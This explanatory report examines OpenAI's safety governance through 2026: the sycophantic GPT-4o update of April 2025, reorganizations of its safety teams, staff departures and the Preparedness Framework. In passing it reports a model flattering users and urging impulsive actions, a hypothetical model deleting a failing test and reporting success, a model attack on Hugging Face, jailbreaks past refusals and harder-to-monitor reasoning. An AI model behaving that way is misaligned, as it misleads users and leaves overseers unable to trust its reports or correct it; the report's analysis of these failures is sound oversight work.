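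In 2024, OpenAI began studying another risk, emotional dependence, after giving ChatGPT a more humanlike voice. Outside testers had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

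The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Because so many people use ChatGPT, even rare harms can affect large numbers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cited OpenAI data from 2025, in which about three million users showed signs of serious problems such as psychosis, mania, self-harm or emotional reliance on AI. More than a million talked to the chatbot about suicide every week. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

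### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please people by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions."

The cause was in post-training. At this stage the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether a response is correct and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

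A signal like this can change which answer scores highest even if it counts for less than the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward signal scores an honest reply about the restaurant at 8 and a flattering one at 6. Users prefer flattery, so their feedback scores the honest reply at 4 and the flattering one at 9. The table shows the combined scores.

| Weight of user feedback (invented numbers) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
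|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Training still favors honesty when users' clicks make up 20% of the reward, but at 30% it favors flattery, even though the main signal counts for more than twice as much as the clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was similar in that it believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Other changes, such as better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

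By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode.

### What the checks missed

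The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and done well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their results with those for the old one. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up clicks, which the training had also rewarded, so the model was likely to do well whether or not its advice was good.

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No launch test specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy.

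The remaining check was human judgment. Before each launch, experienced model designers talk with the new version, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks." Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favorable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

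OpenAI did not identify the testers' team. According to Gizmodo, the New York Times found that members of Model Behavior had discussed sycophancy before the release, but the company gave more weight to its metrics. The two accounts are consistent, and OpenAI had little reason to say it overrode its own experts unless it had.

OpenAI's first explanation, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, had been much shorter. The online essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin." In its second explanation, on May 2, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good.

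This promise was significant because it meant an expert's doubts could outweigh users' approval. However, OpenAI did not say whose doubts would count or who would decide. Nor did it say that any team, including Model Behavior, had the right to stop a launch.

Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem, because the earlier version that OpenAI restored in April had it too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Sam Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

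### The move into post-training

In August 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that Model Behavior's researchers would join Post Training, a larger research group, and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. The news site TechCrunch saw the memo and reported on it in early September, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025).

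Jang, who founded Model Behavior, left at about the same time as it lost its separate position. She left to start OAI Labs, a research group that would invent and prototype new ways for people to work with AI. She would report to Chen for the time being, according to Crypto News Navigator's *OpenAI reorganizes teams, merging Model Behavior with Post Training*. The reports do not mention any job losses or changes to the researchers' duties.

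There is a good case for the move, because a model's manner comes largely from the reward signals used in post-training. A researcher inside that group who notices flattery can propose giving less weight to users' clicks, then train another version and see whether the flattery goes away, while a researcher outside it has to report the problem and rely on others to act. The trouble in April seems to have come from combining several changes that had looked harmless separately. Someone working with the trainers every day might have noticed it when the changes were first combined, rather than shortly before the launch.

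The case against the move is that Model Behavior's new manager also led the people who train ChatGPT. They are responsible for making it useful and appealing, and OpenAI judges their success by users' reactions. A researcher who thought a popular new version was too flattering now had to take the complaint to Schwarzer, whose group had built it. If Schwarzer disagreed, Chen might never hear of the dispute. When Jang led Model Behavior, she could presumably have raised it with more senior executives herself.

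The April update weakens this objection, however. Model Behavior was still a separate team when OpenAI released the update, but its discussions of sycophancy did not prevent the release. Because the team could not block a launch, its separation had given users little protection. Joining post-training probably gave the researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models but somewhat less independence in judging the results. Whether users were better off depended mostly on whether OpenAI kept its promise to let such judgments block a launch.

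### Andrea Vallone and users in distress

OpenAI's Model Policy research team also worked on how ChatGPT responds to people. Andrea Vallone founded the team and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In 2025 she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Lawsuits over suicides linked to ChatGPT had made the question urgent for the company.

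Vallone left OpenAI at the end of 2025, after three years, and joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a successor. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* cited two people familiar with her departure, who said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to a request for comment.

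The job was difficult because the qualities many people like in a chatbot, such as warmth, memory and constant availability, also make it easier to become dependent on. A company can train a model to give a crisis line's number to someone who mentions suicide without making it less pleasant for anyone else, but discouraging attachment may make the product less attractive to the people who use it most.

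The research so far fits this explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found a newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. The model still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

### OpenAI's only ethicist

OpenAI hired Chloé Bakalar as head of ethics in August 2025, the same month as Chen's memo. Bakalar, a political scientist, had spent almost four years as Meta's chief ethicist. At OpenAI she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, relations between people and AI, and whether machines could be conscious, according to Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*.

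Bakalar left in July 2026, the same month OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it did not plan to replace her directly. Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*, also reported that OpenAI had not named a replacement. Her reasons for leaving are not public. In March she had told IE Insights, a business school's magazine, that a single multi-billion-dollar corporation should not set the rules for a technology that affects billions of people, but she did not present this as a complaint about her employer.

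An OpenAI spokesperson responded that AI ethics does not belong to one person or team, and that several research teams consider it as they build models. One ethicist could not have reviewed every decision in a company of thousands, so OpenAI had to rely on other employees too. But researchers with a model to finish have less time for questions that are not urgent, such as whether a chatbot should say it cares about someone. An ethicist could work on such a question for months and disagree with the team that built the chatbot. There is no sign that Bakalar had the power to stop a launch, but she did not need it to be useful in this way.

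### Who maintains the Model Spec

The Model Spec is the written standard for ChatGPT's behavior. Jang started it in 2024 with John Schulman, according to *OpenAI Podcast*, StationLM's guide to the company's podcast. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI's technical Alignment team was the guest when the podcast discussed the Spec in March 2026. His appearance suggests that the Alignment team had taken on a leading role, but OpenAI has not named the team as the document's owner.

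OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that month, describes no single owner of the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI argues that this is necessary because no one person can keep in mind all of a model's behaviors, how the company trains them and what effects they have.

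The arrangement partly addresses the objection to moving Model Behavior. Schwarzer did not gain sole control of the official standard when those researchers joined post-training, and a manager who wanted to permit more flattery would have needed other departments to agree to a public change. But if the Spec turns out to have a harmful gap, it will be hard to tell who should have noticed it.

A good written standard also does not ensure good training, as OpenAI had learned in April 2025. The Spec commits the company to training models to benefit users, not to increase revenue or time on ChatGPT that doesn't help them. Outsiders can't check this directly because they can't see the reward signals. They can check some of the results using test scenarios that OpenAI published in March 2026, which cover as much of the Spec as possible.

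The revision of October 29, 2026, did not assign the Spec to a team either. OpenAI said that the company writes it, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version's five values ask models to be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

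The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar overall, but objected to some of the cuts. The old Spec included sections called "love humanity" and "be curious," and asked for kindness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he argued that these were never matters of style and that removing much of them was a mistake.

The objection has some force, because in April 2025 a model sounded kind while giving bad advice, and a standard that explains kindness could help testers tell when a model is kind and when it only sounds kind. But some of the old rules had probably become unnecessary. For example, OpenAI once advised its models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation, and newer models learn to do so in training. With fewer written rules about manner, more depends on the judgment of the people who train ChatGPT and the people who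 test how it feels to talk to. Many of them have worked in the same group since Chen's memo.

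## Moving safety teams under research leadership

Model Behavior had only about 14 researchers. In July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, made a similar change to OpenAI's safety teams as a whole, placing them under an executive who was also responsible for research. The change was biggest for Safety Systems, which had reported to Sam Altman until that spring. The Alignment team had been part of research since OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, and the head of Alignment now took charge of both teams.

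### Alignment after Superalignment

According to Obsolete, John Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment research when Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and led it for only about three months before leaving for Anthropic that August. He was the third leader OpenAI's alignment researchers had lost since the spring, after Leike and Ilya Sutskever.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a successor to Schulman. A month after he left, it put Joshua Achiam in charge of Mission Alignment, but that was a different job. The next known leader of the technical work is Mia Glaese, whom the Wired report *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) described as vice president of research and head of alignment. She may have held the post for a long time by then, but for up to 23 months people outside the company could not tell who was responsible for its research on controlling more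 capable models.

In 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, in part because it can set the two groups against each other. People who train models may see a separate safety team as outsiders who slow them down, and the safety team may assume that nobody else cares about the risks. Critics of the new structure worried that it seemed to put more power directly in Altman's hands.

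### How many safety researchers left in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he estimated that about 30 people there had been working on issues related to AGI safety and only about 16 remained, which means nearly half had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

The estimate seems to be Kokotajlo's own count rather than a figure from company records. He had left four months earlier, so he must have learned of the later departures from other people, perhaps friends still on the safety staff. Goldman named eight people who had left, including Schulman. Sutskever and Leike bring the total to ten, and it reaches twelve if the estimate includes Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee. The number of departures is therefore probably about right.

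The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, and people on other teams worked on related problems. If the true total was 40, the same 14 departures would be 35% of the staff, which would still be a heavy loss for one year.

OpenAI did not dispute the numbers. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson was mostly defending the systems OpenAI had already built, whereas Kokotajlo was talking about the people who prepared for later ones.

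Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company focused more on products, though he could not speak for everyone who left. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so OpenAI may have lost less of the research than the head count suggests.

The losses could affect current products too. Goldman pointed out that research on controlling future AGI had produced some of the best methods for controlling today's models, such as ways to keep them from writing malware. Other prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the danger from AGI was overhyped and AGI itself was decades away. On that view, OpenAI could do without these specialists. But OpenAI announced the start of the "AGI era" only two years later, which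 makes it harder to argue that the company had plenty of time to replace them.

The number of people working on safety in a broader sense was much larger by 2026. Zico Kolter testified that May that there were about 200, which was about 4% of the roughly 4,500 employees The Information counted in July. Kolter included people who build safeguards for current products and investigate misuse, so his figure doesn't show that OpenAI replaced the researchers it had lost. OpenAI could have 200 people working on safety and still have fewer than 30 working on how to control AI more capable than people.

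### What Safety Systems covered

Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems until she left OpenAI in 2024 and cofounded Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over from her.

Kolter testified that Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations, and that the Alignment team helped train models in ways that "align with human values," according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He said the rest was mostly Preparedness, several groups that carried out investigations, and a model policy team that worked on the Model Spec.

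In practice, the work overlapped. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported that Heidecke's work included model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards. With rule-based rewards, people write rules for good answers, and an AI system scores the model's answers against them during training, so nobody has to rate each answer by hand. The scores push the model toward answers that follow the rules. For example, a rule might require the model to refuse a request for a weapon politely and without giving useful details. Because this method trains a model to behave as intended, it could as easily have been a project of the Alignment team.

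The division between the two groups made more sense in 2023, when misuse of current products and bad aims in future AI seemed like separate problems. By 2026, products already on sale were misbehaving in ways users had not requested. Zeff reported that OpenAI said GPT-5.6, which it launched the week of the merger, showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model deletes the test that detects the bug and reports success. Safety Systems might find this during its checks before launch. To prevent it, Alignment has to work out why training led the model to do this, and then the people who run the training have to change it. If these groups report to different executives, they may have to negotiate at each step over whose problem it is.

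### Altman gives up direct oversight

Safety Systems reported directly to the chief executive for at least part of Heidecke's time in charge. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a message in which Altman told staff that he was hiring Fidji Simo to run the company's applications business. He wrote that this would let him focus more on research, computing power and Safety Systems, "which will continue to report directly to me." The arrangement therefore predated the message, but OpenAI has not said when it began.

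That August, The Verge reported in *The power shift inside OpenAI* that the people expected to report to Altman included Heidecke, Chen, Greg Brockman, the president, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The head of safety and the head of research were therefore equals. If Heidecke thought a model needed more testing and Chen disagreed, Altman would have had to decide.

In March 2026, ten months after promising to spend more time on safety, Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He did so to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale," according to The Information. He also told staff that the company had finished the initial development of its next major model.

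It is not clear who took over the safety teams from Altman. Chen is a likely candidate, since he announced their next manager in July. Safety Systems stopped reporting directly to the chief executive about four months before the merger, though the merger attracted far more attention. Critics in 2024 had feared the opposite, that Altman was taking too much control of safety for himself.

Altman's withdrawal may have hurt the safety teams less than it seems. A chief executive who spends most of the week on data centers and investors has little time to read test results, and a manager who knows the models well may respond sooner. But direct access to the chief executive is most useful in a serious dispute, when the head of safety needs someone who can overrule every other executive.

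### The merger of July 2026

Zeff first reported the merger on July 10, 2026, after seeing Chen's memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI before, would run Safety Systems for the time being and report to Glaese. Heidecke had told colleagues that week that he was leaving.

Chen said OpenAI made the change because it was training new models much more often than before and had greatly shortened the time between releases. According to Chen, this increased the demands on safety staff and created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." In a statement to Zeff, Chen also said safety work should be part of developing frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

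Faster releases might call for a different organizational structure. Suppose a full set of safety tests takes four weeks. If a company releases a model every six months, its testers can wait until training is finished, and the company still has plenty of time to apply their findings to the next model. If it releases a model every six weeks, testing takes up two-thirds of the cycle, and the next model is probably already in training before the results arrive. The testers then need to know what the trainers are planning, and the trainers need to hear about problems as they come up, both of which are easier in a single organization.

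The same facts could also justify hiring more testers or releasing models less often, but the published parts of the memo mention neither option. Chen treated the pace as something safety staff had to adapt to, although as head of research he had more influence over it than almost anyone else at OpenAI. His argument for integration is reasonable if the pace is fixed, but it doesn't show that the pace was safe.

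The merger did not involve the Preparedness team. When the merger became public, Engadget noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness. The disputed change to that team came about three weeks later.

### Heidecke and Agarwal leave

Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not public. According to Zeff, the reorganization came first, so it may have contributed. Heidecke had reported to the chief executive until a few months earlier and would now have reported to Glaese, which many executives would take as a demotion. He may also have decided to leave before the reorganization, and OpenAI could have used his exit as a convenient time to rearrange the teams. The company appointed Jain as interim head and began looking for a permanent one, which suggests it had no successor ready.

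Chen publicly thanked Heidecke for his contributions. An unnamed source told Axios that people saw that summer's departures in general as a long-overdue clearing out of leaders who had performed badly. This is poor evidence about Heidecke's work, because the article was mostly about commercial executives, such as the chief revenue officer, and the source did not mention any failure by him.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July. Axios did not give a reason. OpenAI had now lost Heidecke and Agarwal, the two people who had done the most to cover the vacancy at Preparedness in 2025. At the end of July, it moved Dylan Scandinaro, who had later filled the post, to other work.

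When an experienced safety manager leaves, a company keeps its written rules and test results but can lose informal knowledge, such as which test gave misleading results last time or which warning turned out to matter. Jain had led safety teams and probably knew much of this. But a new head usually has less standing than an established one in an argument over a launch, and an interim head, who may want the permanent job, has a reason to avoid such arguments.

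### Two managers between safety and the chief executive

The table shows the reporting lines as far as they are known. Each arrow points from a person to that person's manager.

| Period | Alignment | Safety Systems |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | Schulman, within research | Weng; manager not public |
| Late 2024 to March 2026 | No leader publicly known at first, later Glaese; within research | Heidecke → Altman, by May 2025 at the latest |
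| March to July 2026 | Glaese → Chen → Altman | Heidecke; new manager not public |
| From July 2026 | Glaese → Chen → Altman | Jain → Glaese → Chen → Altman |

The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* links Glaese to Chen. It is not a strong source, but the link is very likely because Glaese was a vice president of research and Chen ran research.

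The head of Safety Systems had reported directly to Altman, but after the merger there were two managers between them. Alignment's reporting line stayed the same, with Glaese reporting to Chen and Chen to Altman. "Merging safety and research" is therefore slightly misleading, because the alignment researchers were already in the research organization and the merger added the other safety teams.

Extra layers of management can weaken a warning. Suppose Jain's staff think there is a one in five chance that a new model will help people break into hospital computers. Jain might tell Glaese that the team has serious concerns. Glaese, who has heard from researchers who consider the test unrealistic, might tell Chen that opinions differ. Chen might then tell Altman that the safety team has reviewed the model and is working through the remaining issues. All three could be honest, and Altman would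 still not know how worried the testers were. Written reports reduce this problem if they reach him unedited.

The effect also depends on whom the safety staff disagree with. When Simo stepped down in July, OpenAI said that Brockman would continue to lead the product teams and also take charge of marketing and sales. If those teams want to launch a model before Jain's staff are satisfied, Jain's chain of managers now leads to Chen, who can argue with Brockman as an equal. Chen may be a more powerful ally than a head of safety would be alone. But if the dispute is with the researchers who trained the model, Chen manages them too and has to judge between two parts of his own organization.

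### Speed and safety under one executive

One executive below Altman is now responsible for both how fast OpenAI trains its models and whether they are safe. This is clearest for Chen, who runs all of research. Glaese's title also includes both, but reports on the merger do not specify which research teams she manages besides Alignment, so it is hard to say how much of her job depends on speed.

The merger lowered the level at which one person can settle a conflict between safety and research. In 2025, a serious disagreement between Heidecke and Chen had to reach Altman, who as chief executive was responsible for both. Since the merger, Chen or even Glaese can settle a similar one without Altman hearing of it.

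According to The Next Web, critics say a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. They are probably right about independence, since the safety staff's managers are now also responsible for research, as Model Behavior's were after its move. Their claim about the power to delay is less certain, because Heidecke may have had little formal power to lose. Reporting to Altman gave him a way to appeal, but there is no public evidence that he could stop a launch himself.

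Supporters of integration can point to Glaese's background as well. She was head of alignment before the merger, so OpenAI put its safety teams under someone who already worked on making models behave as intended, rather than someone who had only worked on making them more capable. They can also argue, as with Model Behavior's move, that a researcher who works with the people training the models can fix a problem that an outsider could only report.

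The two sides are mostly talking about different stages of development. Integration helps most while OpenAI is still building a model and can fix problems easily. Once the model is finished and the launch date is set, fixes are harder to make, and this is when independence helps most. A company can have both if its safety researchers work alongside the people training the model and a separate group that does not answer to the head of research makes the final check. After July, OpenAI's safety teams worked alongside the people training its models. OpenAI did not mention a separate group for the final check in its statements about the merger, though the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee still existed.

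The new structure did not prevent OpenAI from slowing its next model in early August over the model's cyber capabilities. But TNW pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made that decision. A request from Jain or Glaese would suggest that safety staff still had influence after the merger, while an order from Altman or the board over the objections of research managers would support the critics.

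### After the merger

On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety," without the word "interim." The company may have given her the job permanently by then, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title in a statement denying that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. Journalists had often shortened Heidecke's title, head of safety systems, to "head of safety."

The Alignment side was less stable. In August, Axios relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization." The company was dealing with its models' attack on Hugging Face at the time. It is not clear which alignment teams moved or whether their managers changed, so the reporting lines in the table's last row may have changed again by December, at least below Glaese.

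More people left in the fall. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute.

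The three described their work in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had helped lead the program for writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Such monitoring had become harder with OpenAI's newest models, and Korbak was trying to find out why. Both had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, with Korbak serving as the technical contact for METR.

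Few others on the staff of about 200 are likely to have known these problems as well as the three people who were dismissed. The three had also worked closely with outside experts, who provide a kind of check that does not depend on OpenAI's managers.

Employees outside the safety teams were also concerned about the pace that Chen described. In late July, less than three weeks after news of the merger, OpenAI employees and others in the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 people at OpenAI signed it, about one in eleven employees and nearly twice the number Kolter had said were working on safety.

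## Who can hold back a release

After July 2026, a safety researcher who thought a finished model was too dangerous to sell had to persuade managers who also ran research. OpenAI's written rules also provide a route for such a warning outside that chain of managers. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reviews the test results and gives advice. The chief executive, whom the board can overrule, decides whether to release the model.

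### A dangerous biology score under the 2023 rules

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. In a test, students who have taken one introductory course try to write instructions for making and spreading a known pathogen. All of them have a search engine, but only those who also have a version of the model without safeguards succeed.

Under the first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, the Preparedness team ran such tests and graded the results. A model that let anyone with basic training create a known biological threat got a "high" grade, the second most serious of four. OpenAI then had to protect the model against theft and could not release it until safeguards brought the grade down to "medium." These safeguards could include training the model to refuse such requests or offering it only to trusted customers.

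The team would repeat the test on the version with safeguards. If a few students still succeeded, and the team kept the grade at "high" and recommended against release, the Safety Advisory Group would assess the case. Its chair would then forward the case and a draft of possible next steps to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee), with copies to the board and the Preparedness team.

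The chief executive made the final decision. OpenAI banned the release of a "high" model, but it also gave the chief executive the last word on changes to the grades and to the framework itself. A chief executive who thought the students' success was a fluke could approve a lower grade, and the release would then comply with the rules. Only the board could reverse that decision.

### The same model in late 2026

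This model still counts as "high" under the second version of the framework, from April 2025. The grade is based on a comparison with the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI cannot lower it by pointing out that other companies' chatbots already give students the same help.

Automated tests now provide the first evidence. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study by outside experts. If the group concludes that the model has reached the "high" threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen and what would prevent each one. For example, a student might ask for the instructions, and the model should refuse. Another might get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed for that purpose, and a monitoring system would have to block the answer. A banned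 student might open a new account, so OpenAI might need to check customers' identities.

The group judges whether these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, request more tests, propose stronger safeguards, or suggest a more limited release. But the chief executive decides whether to release and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

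OpenAI no longer requires the model to pass the original test with its safeguards in place, an approach the company now calls "flawed." The change makes sense because a model that has learned to refuse will probably do well on the test, even if a determined attacker could get around the refusals. Examining each safeguard separately is more likely to reveal that weakness.

However, the old rule had a pass mark. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusals stop 90% of dangerous requests and monitoring catches 90% of the rest. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 would succeed. The 2025 rules do not specify whether that is too many. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general approach to preventing misuse but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice." It adds, as some reassurance, that when customers can use a model only through OpenAI's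 servers, the company can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anyone causes a large disaster.

### What changed between the versions

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Team named as responsible | Preparedness tests models, forecasts risks and reports monthly | No team by name; the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework with "the safety organization leader" |
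| Thresholds that bar release | Any grade above "medium" after safeguards, in any of four categories | "High" or "critical" capability in any of three categories, unless safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Role of the board | Receives documents without having to ask; may reverse decisions | Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports; the board may reverse decisions |

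Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 is disputed. The company could have done so without violating its Preparedness Framework, which has not assigned any task to the team by name since April 2025. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to amend the framework or leave much of it with no one to carry it out.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, it also removed one possible reason to block a release under its framework. In 2023, a model persuasive enough to sway a national election would have been rated "high," and OpenAI could not have released it without effective safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) put this change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions at the level of society.

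The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. If another company sold a model that gave the biology students the same help with no monitoring, OpenAI could decide that its own strict monitoring no longer reduced the world's risk by much. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's release, find that relaxing its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent it, because another company could use the same reasoning to relax its own safeguards a little further.

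The 2023 rules entitled the board to a monthly risk report and to documents about decisions without having to request them. The 2025 rules instead give its committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports. Directors may not know what to ask for if they don't know that the staff and the chief executive disagree about a model.

OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the "critical" level. On August 18, 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's next model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The post still linked to the April 2025 framework, and OpenAI does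 not appear to have published a newer one since.

OpenAI therefore released its first "critical" model under rules it had expected to replace by then. Those rules contain no general standard for safeguards at the critical level. OpenAI described the safeguards for this model in detail, but a standard written in advance would have been harder to adjust to fit what the company had managed to build.

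*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, based on which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. The claim in its title is, strictly speaking, correct, because the chief executive can accept any remaining risk. The framework may still have an effect, because publishing the rules makes them more embarrassing for OpenAI to ignore and employees can cite them in an argument.

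### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, which it can renew. In 2023, OpenAI planned to consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework does not mention this. Leadership therefore chooses the people who review its decisions, and it can replace a difficult member within a year without giving a reason.

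Sandhini Agarwal led the group from early 2025 until leaving OpenAI in July 2026. It is not clear who led it before then or who has led it since. The framework does not name the other members, as Obsolete pointed out.

The chief executive does not have to follow the group's advice. OpenAI wrote in both versions that leadership can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster," meaning block a decision by refusing to finish its review. OpenAI also wants the advice to cause as little disruption as possible. In 2023 it called pausing a model's release or development a "last resort (but potentially necessary)."

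There is a case for leaving the decision to the chief executive, who can weigh risks that a safety committee does not consider, such as customers moving to a less careful competitor. One person is also easier to hold responsible than a committee. But the chief executive is under more pressure than anyone to release products, and as that pressure grows, a committee that can only advise has less influence.

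The chief executive can also delegate release decisions. Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety teams in March 2026, and OpenAI has not said whether he also delegated release decisions. If he delegated them to Mark Chen, the head of research, Chen would approve models that his own organization had built.

The group's advice can still be hard to ignore if it is recorded. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with limits for very sensitive information. If the group advised against releasing the biology model and the chief executive released it anyway, employees could find out and complain, and the board's committee could ask for an explanation.

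The group also makes a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a disaster could happen, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI can release a model outside the framework without either of the two reports.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, the day before it published the new version. It said the model was not a frontier model. The company had also released Deep Research, a tool for searching the web, weeks before publishing a safety report that called the tool a frontier model. It is not public whether the group had a say in either case.

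### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month the company dissolved Superalignment. It was to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions." Altman sat on it with other directors and five employees: Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

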